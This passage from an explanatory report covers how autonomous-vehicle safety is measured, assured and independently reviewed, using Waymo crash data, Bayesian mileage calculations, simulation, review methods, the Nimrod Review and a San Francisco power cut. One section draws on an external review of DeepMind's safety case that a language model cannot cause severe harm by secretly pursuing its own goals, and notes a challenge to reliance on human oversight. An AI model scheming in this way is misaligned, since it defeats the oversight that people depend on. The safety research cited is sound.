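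Location matters even more. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. A study by Teoh and colleagues for the insurers' institute IIHS found a human rate of 1.27 across the wider urban area, without correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is probably higher mainly because its cars spend more time on dense city streets, where people crash more often. Waymo's cars had a rate of 0.67 in San Francisco, about half the lower benchmark. The two studies define injury crashes slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but Waymo's advantage doesn't seem to depend entirely on its choice of benchmark.

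Teoh and colleagues' study is also the best independent check on the overall result, although they had to use the mileage Waymo publishes. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32.

Their results for people outside cars are much less certain. Waymo had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian, a ratio of 0.24 (interval 0.03 to 1.69), and three with cyclists, a ratio of 1.19 (interval 0.38 to 3.69). Fifty million miles were therefore not enough to show whether Waymo was safer than human drivers for either group. Waymo's larger data set covers crashes that injured somebody. It includes 7 crashes with pedestrians, compared with the 93 predicted by the human benchmark, and 9 with cyclists,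 compared with 65.

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars. The second comparison partly addresses the objection that Waymo benefits from having new vehicles. The insurer Swiss Re did the analysis with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

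Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, raises several problems with the federal crash reports that most of these studies use, including that some driverless cars carry nobody. Among the crashes Jang compared, somebody was hurt in 28% of those with a driverless car and 66% of those with a human driver. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the 28% rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash hurts somebody. They do not explain Waymo's lower rate of crashes that inflate an airbag.

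Another problem is that the companies write the descriptions of their own crashes. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. When Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the written descriptions, it identified only 7 of these 26. Researchers who rely on the descriptions may therefore understate how often automated cars hit other vehicles.

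Jang used the contact records instead and still found a large difference. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Automated cars could also produce this pattern by braking abruptly and causing other drivers to hit them. However, Teoh and colleagues estimated that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

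The ten-car company can't use any of these results as evidence, because they describe another company's system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much systems can differ. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, a freely available ADS, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It demonstrated 6 of 14 basic driving skills and had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. At that rate, the ten cars would crash about 150 times in 50,000 miles if nobody intervened. The company has to find out where its own system falls between Autoware and Waymo.

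### Combining engineering evidence with clean miles

The rule of three does not account for anything the company knew before it started driving. For example, its cars may have a separate emergency braking system that is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, which should count as some evidence of safety. Zhao, Strigini and three other researchers at two British universities developed a form of conservative Bayesian inference that includes such knowledge without exaggerating it.

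The company first states three numbers:

- p, the highest failure rate it will accept
- ε, a much lower rate that its engineers aimed for
- θ, its confidence, before any road testing, that the system has achieved ε

These numbers don't say how likely each possible failure rate is, so the company has to fill in the rest. The method fills it in with the assumptions that are least favourable to the company. If the system achieved its goal, the method assumes that it did so only just, with a failure rate of exactly ε. If not, it assumes a rate barely above p, because a system that only just misses the limit is the hardest to detect by driving. After n miles without a failure, the company's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

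θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For very low failure rates, the number of miles needed to reach a confidence of c is approximately

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues work through an example based on RAND's. The limit p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the engineers aimed for a system 100 times safer, and the company wants 95% confidence. If the company starts out 90% confident that it has achieved the goal, the expression inside the logarithm is (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9), or 2.11, and its logarithm is 0.747. Dividing by p − ε, about 1.08 per 100 million miles, gives 69 million miles without a death. If the company starts out only 10% confident, it needs 476 million.

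RAND's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two, but its 95% has a different meaning. It means that a system worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record over that distance. In the Bayesian calculation, 95% is the probability that the system meets the limit, given the company's starting assumptions.

For injury crashes, the ten-car company might set a limit of 4 per million miles and aim for 0.4. If it starts out 90% confident, it needs about 208,000 miles without an injury crash, or roughly a year of driving, compared with 750,000 miles under the rule of three. But most of the confidence was there at the start, and the first 50,000 of those miles would raise it only from 90% to 91.5%.

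The method's main weakness is that the required mileage depends heavily on the starting confidence. If a manager raises that confidence to 95%, the formula requires no driving. At 50%, which may be more realistic for a new system, the company would need about 820,000 miles, more than the rule of three requires. The company therefore has to justify its 90% with evidence, and should write down that evidence before the cars go out.

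The calculation also assumes that the miles are independent of one another, which they are not if a car passes the same parked vans 50 times in a day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method for assessors who doubt this assumption.

### What would have happened without the safety driver

The company's supervised miles can make the ADS look safer than it is, because crashes that a safety driver prevents are not counted. Engineers can correct for this with **counterfactual simulation**, in which they work out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

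Suppose a safety driver sees a ball roll out from behind a van and brakes. A child then runs after the ball, but nobody is hurt. The engineers load the car's recordings into a simulator and let the ADS keep driving from the moment the driver took over. The simulated car carries on at 20 mph, and the child appears 15 metres ahead. With the braking figures used for the school crossing, the car stops just short of the child if the ADS starts braking within 0.9 seconds. If the ADS takes 1.2 seconds, the car hits the child at about 12 mph.

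The engineers also have to estimate what the child would have done. The real child ran out in front of a car that was already slowing, and might have stopped if the car had not been slowing. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes using models of how people respond, some of which give one likely response and others a range. It acknowledges that predicting what pedestrians and cyclists will do adds uncertainty. Waymo still considers this kind of simulation very credible, because the real software was driving on a real road almost all the time and engineers have to simulate only the moments after a takeover.

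Near misses are more common than crashes, so a company can learn more from them in a small trial. Suppose the ten cars drive 50,000 miles without an injury crash, but simulation shows that safety drivers prevented two. Without those drivers, the ADS would have had about 40 injury crashes per million miles, ten times the human rate. With only two events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 144. But even the lower end is above the human rate, so the company would have good reason to keep its safety drivers despite having had no injury crashes.

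### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement occurs whenever control passes from the ADS to the human. Zhao and colleagues consider it wrong, and potentially dangerous, to measure safety by the number of disengagements per mile, even though companies can count them easily and a falling rate looks like progress.

The number of disengagements can fall because the ADS has improved. It can also fall because safety drivers have come to trust the ADS and take over too late, because they are watching television and don't take over, or because the company has moved the cars to easier streets. Uber's rule of intervening only when a collision was imminent would also have reduced it.

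Setting a target for disengagements makes this worse. If the company rewards its safety drivers for few disengagements, they will hesitate before taking over, and the trial depends on them to act promptly. The company can avoid this by letting drivers take over whenever they are unsure, then using simulation to find out which takeovers were necessary.

Disengagement counts are still useful for planning. Zhao and colleagues fitted forecasting models to 51 months of Waymo's data, then used the models' past errors to correct later versions. They concluded that such forecasts could help a company plan its road testing. The ten-car company could use such a forecast to estimate how many engineers it will need to review next month's takeovers.

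### When old miles count for new software

Each monthly release covers only about 17,000 miles. If no other miles count, then even with no injury crashes, the company could use the rule of three to show only that the rate is below 180 per million miles, which is 45 times the human rate. It would learn little from driving, however long the trial lasted.

Some of the older evidence still applies. Zhao and colleagues discuss the argument that the crash rate can be treated as constant while the software changes, because a separate safety system may prevent most crashes and may itself stay the same. If the ten cars' emergency braking hasn't changed, its record is still relevant. But a new ADS can get the car into different emergencies, including some that the braking system handles badly. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the constant rate as a first approximation.

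A cautious compromise under the Bayesian method is for the company to count only the new version's miles in n and use the older miles as part of its argument for θ. It then has to explain why the two versions are alike. A new screen for passengers would hardly affect the argument. With a new pedestrian detector, the older miles would lose most of their value as evidence about pedestrians but would still be evidence about the district's traffic.

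Engineers can also run the new version of the software on old recordings. Waymo does this on a large scale because it is much faster than driving the same roads again. The method works best when the new version drives much like the old one. If the new version pulls out earlier at a junction, a cyclist in the recording can't react, so the result depends on a model of what the cyclist would have done.

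**Regression testing** means repeating tests that an earlier version passed, to check that a change hasn't broken something. If the ten-car company changes its software to stop the cars from braking so abruptly, it should rerun its saved cases with cyclists and pedestrians, in case the cars now brake too late. Song and colleagues recommend adding failures, interventions and new situations from the road to these tests.

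The company should test the version that will run in the car. One engineer interviewed by Song and colleagues said that a model can behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's smaller computer. Regression tests are little help with the serious failures another interviewee described, which appear only occasionally and which engineers can't reproduce under the same conditions.

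Passing the saved tests doesn't show how safe the new version is overall. If it passes all 1,000 tests, the rule of three suggests a failure rate below 0.3%, but only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the cars will meet. Saved tests are mostly past problems that engineers have already fixed. The company could test each release more fairly by keeping some cases hidden from the engineers who write the software.

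### Testing enough different situations

A test can only reveal problems in the situations it includes. The United Nations is developing an assessment method that organises testing by scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. It combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after launch. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, explain how a company could use scenarios to estimate risk. For each one, it multiplies three things:

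how often the scenario occurs × the chance of a crash when it does × how severe the crash is

The company then adds up the results for every scenario in the ODD.

Suppose that, in the district where the ten cars drive, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 1,000 miles, and the ADS hits the pedestrian in one simulation out of 10,000. This scenario adds 0.1 crashes per million miles to the company's total. Now suppose a mobility scooter leaves the hospital by the wrong gate once every 10,000 miles, and the ADS would hit it one time in 100. That scenario would add 1 crash per million miles, ten times as many as the first, but the company leaves it out of the total because nobody has thought of it.

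The number of possible scenarios is practically infinite. European researchers are linking scenario databases so that companies can search them together, and are developing measures of how well a selection of scenarios covers an ODD. Companies can also generate scenarios automatically, but one engineer interviewed by Song and colleagues warned that these can be unrealistic. None of the people they interviewed had an established way to tell when coverage was sufficient.

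Missing scenarios are a problem in practice. Liu and colleagues found several previously unknown situations that were unsafe for Autoware. The ten-car company can get some idea of how many scenarios it is missing by recording each time a car meets something that isn't in its collection. If that still happens once every 2,000 miles after three months, the ten cars together are meeting something new about twice a week. Common scenarios matter too, because the company needs to know how the ADS performs in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies.

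### How closely simulation matches the road

Simulated results are useful only if the real car would have behaved the same way. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that test results have value in a safety case only if the company has validated the tools that produced them, including its models of sensors, vehicles and people.

How accurate a simulator has to be depends on what the company wants to learn from it. Song and colleagues explain that a simulator may be good enough to test how an ADS plans its path but not how it perceives the road. For a planning test, the simulator can give the ADS the pedestrian's position directly, but for a perception test it has to reproduce shadows, reflections, materials and the sensors' own faults. A simulator could therefore reliably show whether a car stops for a child it has detected, without providing good evidence that the car would detect a child in a dark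 coat on a wet night.

Measured comparisons between simulation and reality are hard to find. One interviewee told Song and colleagues that developers rarely share comparable results or evaluation procedures. Waymo uses track tests to check parts of its simulator, such as whether a simulated car brakes as hard as the real one, but keeps its specific scenarios and metrics for collision testing private. Volvo's simulations and Thatcham's track tests of the Tempe crash gave broadly similar results for the standard emergency braking, but they covered only that crash.

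A stronger check would compare the crash rate a company predicted before launch with the rate it later measured on the road. Waymo describes its crash data as a way to validate its safety case after deployment, but the comparison it publishes is with human drivers.

The ten-car company can measure its simulator's errors by recreating its 200 track runs in simulation and comparing where each car stopped. Even if the average error is only half a metre, the company should look at the worst errors and at whether the simulated car usually stops in less distance than the real one. It also has to compare the errors with the safety margin. A car travelling at 20 mph needs more than a metre of extra distance to stop if a wet road reduces its braking from 6 metres per second squared to 5. At the school crossing, where the safety driver has only about a metre to spare at 15 mph, a simulator that always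 models a dry road could predict a safe stop when the real car would reach the child.

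## Reviewing the safety case independently

Test miles, simulation and track runs support a safety case only if somebody has correctly judged what they prove. At the ten-car company, the people making that judgement also chose the tests and want the trial to start. Before it starts, somebody who did none of that work should try to show that the argument is wrong.

### A review step by step

The steps below draw partly on a review from outside the car industry. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its language models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or four person-months in all.

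The reviewer and the company first agree on which decision the review is for. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on a deployment or had published it as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to write their own definition. For the ten cars, the decision could be "whether to start a supervised trial with this software, on these streets, for up to 50,000 miles". The company can't then use a favourable review to justify removing its safety drivers.

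The reviewer should disclose who is paying them, whether they helped to write the safety case, and whether they hope for more work from the company. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), which gives guidance to people who review British trials, recommends that reviewers be independent of everyone who runs the trial or writes its safety case, where practicable. Where organisations already work together, it suggests giving the review to a person or department outside the collaboration.

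If there are several reviewers, they should read the safety case separately and write down their doubts before they talk to each other. In the DeepMind review, these first lists contained many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail. Reviewers should also list the hazards they expect before they look at the company's list. Somebody who knows the hospital might include a hazard that the company's engineers missed, such as a mobility scooter leaving by the wrong gate.

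The reviewer then traces each claim to its evidence. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each claim on whether the company has specified a process and whether it has applied that process, and assessing the evidence separately. Uber's phone ban before the Tempe crash, for example, would have scored well on specification but badly on application.

The reviewer then looks for defeaters, the specific reasons why a claim might be false, and checks some of the raw data. The reviewer has to choose the sample, because the company would be tempted to offer its tidiest files. The reviewer can use the rule of three to set the sample size. For example, if 5% of the 300 speed logs from the school crossing tests show a car above the limit, a random sample of 60 has at least a 95% chance of including one of them.

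The reviewers log each finding with the claim it affects, the evidence they saw, what would resolve it, and who must respond and by when. The company can close a finding by supplying new evidence, adding a safeguard or restricting the trial. Otherwise, a named person with the authority to accept the risk must do so in writing. Before finishing, the reviewers should go back to their first lists. When Barrett and colleagues did this, they found a few significant doubts that nobody had followed up.

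Three months is a long time for a company that releases software every month. The ten-car company could commission a full review before the trial starts and then have the reviewer check only the branches of the safety case that each release affects. It would need another full review before removing the safety drivers.

### Defeaters and confidence in Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues used Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes its aim as "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. An Assurance 2.0 safety case has claims, arguments and evidence like any other, but it also records defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. The company must answer each one or explicitly accept it as a residual risk.

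The method also makes the reasoning between claims more explicit. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list five permitted kinds of step:

- making an abstract claim more specific
- replacing a claim with an equivalent or more useful one
- splitting a claim into smaller ones
- calculating a result
- bringing in evidence

A "side claim" justifies a step in the argument. For example, if the company splits "the car is safe at the crossing" into four smaller claims, the side claim is that those four cover everything that matters. Reviewers can then challenge the split, which they might otherwise overlook while checking the four claims.

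Suppose a reviewer examines the claim that safety drivers react soon enough to stop within 15 metres at the school crossing. At 15 mph, they have about 1.7 seconds to react, according to the stopping formula. When the company tested 20 drivers with surprise failures on a track, they reacted in 1.3 seconds on average, so the claim looks sound.

The reviewer asks for the individual times and finds that three drivers took longer than 1.7 seconds. The slowest took 2.1 seconds and would have reached the child at about 13 mph. The trial manager replies that all three were new and have since had more training, but nobody has tested this claim. The company decides to lower the speed limit at the crossing to 10 mph, which gives drivers about 3 seconds.

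| | Before the defeater | After the defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Safety drivers react soon enough to stop within 15 metres at 15 mph | Safety drivers react soon enough to stop within 15 metres at 10 mph |
| Evidence | Average reaction time of 1.3 seconds | All 20 reaction times, the slowest 2.1 seconds |
| Time available | 1.7 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Recorded doubts | None | Twenty successes can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 15% |

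The new claim needs further work. The company chose 10 mph after seeing the results, so it should test the drivers again at that speed. The claim that the car never exceeds 15 mph near the crossing also has to change, and the 300 test approaches don't support the revised version. If the company accepts the remaining doubt about slow drivers, it has to record who accepted it and why.

Reviewers can go further and write a counter-case, an argument that the trial is not safe enough. Barrett and colleagues wrote three. In one, they challenged DeepMind's reliance on human oversight, partly because people can trust automation too much. Reviewers of the ten-car trial could start from the same point and cite the drivers in the experiment by Victor and colleagues who crashed while watching the road.

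To judge how much confidence a piece of evidence deserves, a reviewer asks how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The school crossing case includes 200 track runs in which the ADS gave way to a dummy. The chance of 200 successes in a row is

- 13% if the ADS fails once in 100 encounters
- 82% if it fails once in 1,000
- 98% if it fails once in 10,000

The result is about six times as likely if the failure rate is one in 1,000 as it is if the rate is one in 100, so it is useful evidence against the higher rate. But it hardly helps to distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

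Barrett and colleagues gave verbal grades such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of numerical probabilities, which would have been too subjective. They often found moderate support for a narrow claim about the tests and only weak support for the broader claim about deployment. The two graders found that grading made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that the grades were not directly useful.

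A reviewer's confidence can affect how much testing a company needs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that nobody could test an aircraft system for long enough to demonstrate its safety that way alone, so certification also relies on prior confidence that the system has few or no critical faults. In the Bayesian method for the ten cars, a defeater that reduced the starting confidence from 90% to 50% would roughly quadruple the mileage the company needs.

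Chen and colleagues consider Assurance 2.0 a strong framework, but say that measuring confidence and handling defeaters remain difficult in practice, and that it lacks a standard way to check that an argument is complete. They propose looking for gaps under six headings borrowed from manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under "measurement", a reviewer of the reaction tests might ask whether the clock started when the dummy appeared or when the ADS failed to brake.

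### Choosing a reviewer

No kind of reviewer has the best access, the most expertise and the least reason to be lenient.

| Reviewer | Access | Expertise | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | Can open any log and question any engineer | Knows the system well but may share the company's assumptions | Depends on the company for pay and promotion |
| Paid consultant | Whatever the contract allows | Has seen other companies' safety cases | Wants to be hired again |
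| Certification body | Mainly what it needs to check against a standard | Strong on standards and audits, perhaps weaker on a new ADS | Client pays, but a careless certificate could damage its reputation |
| Regulator | Can be wide if the law gives it powers to demand records | Varies, and specialists are scarce | Answers to the public but may face political pressure to approve or refuse |

The ten-car company could use an internal reviewer for every software release and a consultant for the full review. The internal reviewer should report to the board, because the head of safety owns the safety case and the trial manager wants to run the trial. The consultant's contract should guarantee access to logs and require payment whatever the consultant concludes.

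The hospital and the insurer may also want to review the safety case. Zenzic counts landowners, insurers and highway authorities as reviewers, but expects them to do only a high-level check, which doesn't require expertise in the technology. They may receive a shortened version of the safety case, and they "accept" a trial if the company shows enough diligence, without certifying it as safe. A hospital's estates manager can reasonably do this, as long as nobody later describes it as an independent technical review.

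Local reviewers can still find things a consultant would miss. Zenzic suggests they tell the company about school hours, roadworks, bus routes and accident blackspots, preferably before it writes the safety case.

### Waymo's internal arrangement

As Favarò and colleagues explained in 2023, a team led by certified safety experts writes Waymo's safety case. The team is independent of the people who developed and run the evaluation methods that produce the evidence, such as collision avoidance tests. The owners of those methods and other internal experts then check that the team has described the methods and their limits correctly. A third internal reviewer, independent of the others, checks for bias. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement and shows the independent assurance staff as separate from the people who approve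 releases.

An author who didn't design a test is more likely to ask what it leaves out, but could also misunderstand it, so the method owner's check is useful. It also helps that the safety experts write the first draft, because if the method owners wrote it, the safety experts might edit the argument without questioning it.

Waymo writes its arguments in tables. Besides claims and evidence, each table has a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where authors must state alternatives and explain why they rejected them. Waymo added these columns partly because critics say that diagrams of safety arguments encourage confirmation bias. However, an author who dislikes an alternative may still describe a weak version of it.

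All of these people work for Waymo. Favarò and colleagues describe methods but not results, so an outsider can't learn from their paper how often the last reviewer has rejected a claim or delayed a release.

### What outside assessors examined

Several American companies have also hired outside assessors. "Independently assessed" means something different in each case.

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited the processes in Waymo's safety case programme. According to Waymo (2025), it examined the policies for creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the safety case, then checked through interviews and other means that staff followed them. Waymo announced the audit in November 2025 and paused freeway rides six months later because its cars had driven into construction zones. The audit may have been thorough, but a company can follow a good process and still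 reach a wrong conclusion about construction zones.

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, hired the American firm Edge Case in early 2026. In its announcement, Edge Case said it had spent three months reviewing the structure of the whole safety case and a sample of the claims. It chose the sample itself and had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff, so it could examine the evidence more closely than an audit of policies would. But Aurora was already expanding its driverless network, so the review came too late to inform the decision to begin driverless operation.

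Aurora's chief executive sits on the board of Edge Case, whose reviewers assessed Aurora. Edge Case disclosed this and said that he does not select projects or influence reports. A stricter test of independence would still have ruled its reviewers out.

Gatik, another lorry company, chose one firm, Edge Case, to help develop its safety case and another, TÜV SÜD, to assess it, according to Gatik's *Setting a New Standard for Safe, Scalable Driverless Operations* (2024). The planned assessment covered safe testing, safety culture, engineering quality, cybersecurity, vehicle safety and compliance with UL 4600. Gatik promised not to operate driverless lorries at scale until outsiders had validated the work.

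Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025) describes TÜV SÜD's preliminary assessment of Gatik's approach to its safety case and to functional safety, which deals with the risks from system faults. It calls the result a "flawless progress report". TÜV SÜD found the approach consistent with its own framework but had not, at that stage, validated the finished safety case.

| Company and assessor | What the assessor examined | Reported conclusion |
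|---|---|---|
| Waymo, TÜV SÜD | Policies for the safety case, and whether staff followed them | Meets an industry best practice and an international standard for assurance cases |
| Aurora, Edge Case | The whole structure and a sample of claims | Well structured, in line with best practice and actively maintained |
| Gatik, TÜV SÜD | Approach to the safety case and functional safety, as a preliminary check | Consistent with TÜV SÜD's framework |

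None of the three announcements lists a problem that the assessor found. Four person-months of work on the DeepMind case produced a long list of problems, so it would be surprising if these assessors had found none. The companies may have fixed the problems before the announcements, but readers can't judge from the announcements how thorough the assessors were.

Waymo and Aurora are also connected to the standard their assessors both used, a best practice published in October 2025 by an industry consortium, AVSC (2025). AutoVision News (2023) listed both companies among the consortium's core members. Companies often help write technical standards because they have the expertise, but an assessor who checks only against such a standard won't question what it leaves out.

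Torc, which is also developing driverless lorries, describes a wider review, in which a third party assesses the framework, the argument, and the quality of the evidence for each claim. The ten-car company's safety case is small enough for a consultant to assess all three.

### The Nimrod Review

A safety case can pass through several organisations without anyone examining it properly. The standard example is the safety case for the RAF Nimrod, one of which caught fire and was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct.

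BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case a few years earlier for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the Review, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and had not properly assessed the danger of fire from the duct, but gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading them.

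Several of these faults could recur in a vehicle trial:

- **Unfinished hazards.** The ten-car company could start its trial with rows of its risk table still marked "further work needed". A rule that no hazard may be open at launch would help only if somebody counts them.
- **An adviser with no defined task.** A consultant whose contract mentions only "independent support" could attend every meeting and never open a log.
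- **Reliance on somebody else's check.** The hospital might accept the trial because the insurer did, while the insurer assumes that the consultant examined the evidence.
- **Belief that the system is already safe.** Nimrods had been flying since 1969, which made the safety case look like a formality. The ten cars have no such record yet, but after a year without an injury crash their managers may feel the same way.

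QinetiQ endorsed the Nimrod safety case without correcting any of these faults. The ten-car company can at least ask each reviewer to list the documents they read and the claims they checked.

### How many flaws reviewers find

The evidence for independent review is thin. Barrett and colleagues show that outsiders can find serious problems in a published safety case, but they report only one review, with no comparison group. Nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed, or whether six experienced people without Assurance 2.0 would have found the same ones. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work found more problems on first reading, which suggests that expertise may matter as much as the method. Bloomfield, who helped to develop Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the paper. The announcements about Waymo, Aurora and Gatik give no detection rates either.

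The ten-car company can make its own rough estimate by having two people review the same branch separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws, which suggests that each list of this kind contains about half of what is there. The estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. This assumes that they worked independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers will tend to miss the subtle ones, so more than 4 probably remain.

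Another way to test a reviewer is to plant flaws in a copy of the safety case, such as a test result from an old software version, and count how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds only three out of ten shouldn't be the only check, and even one who finds all ten may miss real flaws, because planted ones are often more obvious.

Researchers are also trying language models as reviewers. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes prompts for scoring a safety case against one stated criterion, and includes a safety case for Baidu's Apollo self-driving system. A company could run such a check on every release and test it with the same planted flaws. The model would have only what the company gave it, so it could detect a claim with no evidence but not a parked van hiding the crossing.

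### Signs of a weak review

An outsider who can't judge the safety case can often still judge the review from its records. The signs below are not proof, because each can have a reasonable explanation.

| Sign | Possible good reason | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer rejected no claims | The company corrected them in earlier drafts | The earlier drafts and the edit log |
| The reviewer saw no logs | The review covered only policies | The agreed scope, and who did check the logs |
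| The company closed findings by changing the wording | The original claim was too broad | The matching change to the cars, streets or speed limits |
| The company fixed the launch date beforehand | It had to hire drivers and inform residents | Who could have postponed it, and which findings were open that day |

Rewording is the hardest of these to spot. In the reaction time example, the company could have changed "safety drivers react soon enough" to "safety drivers typically react soon enough". The new claim would be true and the finding would look closed, but the three slow drivers would still be driving past the school at 15 mph. When the company lowered the limit to 10 mph, it changed the trial as well as the claim.

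Even the review process can make rejection unlikely. In Zenzic's example flowchart, the reviewer either accepts the safety case or explains what is missing, and the company tries again. A company that keeps trying will eventually be accepted unless the reviewer can also reject the safety case outright. The ten-car company should give its reviewer that option in writing.

A fixed launch date puts pressure on everyone, including the assessor. In April 2025 Gatik said it would launch driverless operations at scale that year, when TÜV SÜD had completed only a preliminary assessment. Gatik also wrote that safety "is not a race", and may have been willing to wait. But an assessor who finds a serious flaw in November is under pressure if the client has promised to launch in December. The ten-car company could avoid this pressure by announcing that its trial will start four weeks after the reviewer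 closes the last serious finding.

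## Testing managers' assumptions about safety

A reviewer works mostly from what the company has written, but managers also act on beliefs that nobody has put in the safety case, often because they seem too obvious to state. For example, a trial manager who believes a stopped car can't hurt anyone won't pay for a recovery truck near the hospital or ask the engineers to log how long each car stands still.

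The missing log is the bigger problem because an unstated belief can determine which data the company collects, and those data may then never contradict it. If nobody times stationary cars, for example, the monthly reports won't include any that stood still for too long. A claim in the safety case, by contrast, has evidence attached to it and, ideally, an indicator that would show when it stops being true.

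These beliefs tend to be about the machine, the people or the record.

| Subject | Typical belief | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "A stopped car is a safe car" | The car stops across an ambulance entrance or on a level crossing |
| People | "Staff will speak up" | A safety driver fears losing shifts, or complained last month and saw nothing change |
| Record | "No crashes means low risk" | The cars have driven too little, or safety drivers prevented the crashes |

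Someone can find managers' assumptions about safety by going through the budget, the rota and the launch schedule and asking what would have to be true for each line to make sense. For example, having one person in the control room at night makes sense only if two cars never need help at once. Uber made a similar assumption when it cut its crews to one operator per car.

### The San Francisco power cut

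On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its driverless cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go, and waits at the junction for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. During a larger outage one Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But by early evening they were sending requests faster than the assistants could answer, which left some cars waiting at junctions.

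The city's evidence is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
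| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline for emergency crews |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests to remote assistants rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher reports a Waymo car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
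| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of Waymo cars causing problems than at any other time that day |

The reports peaked after Waymo suspended the service. A company that stops accepting passengers still has to get its cars off the street.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic signals. The stops involved at most 829 cars, some of which stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

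SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was higher, because staff were too busy to record everything. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

### Which assumption failed

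Waymo assumed that a car could safely wait at a dark signal because an assistant would soon answer. This is reasonable for one car at one junction. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That can be enough when cars need help at different times and for different reasons, but in a power cut hundreds of cars may need the same answer within an hour.

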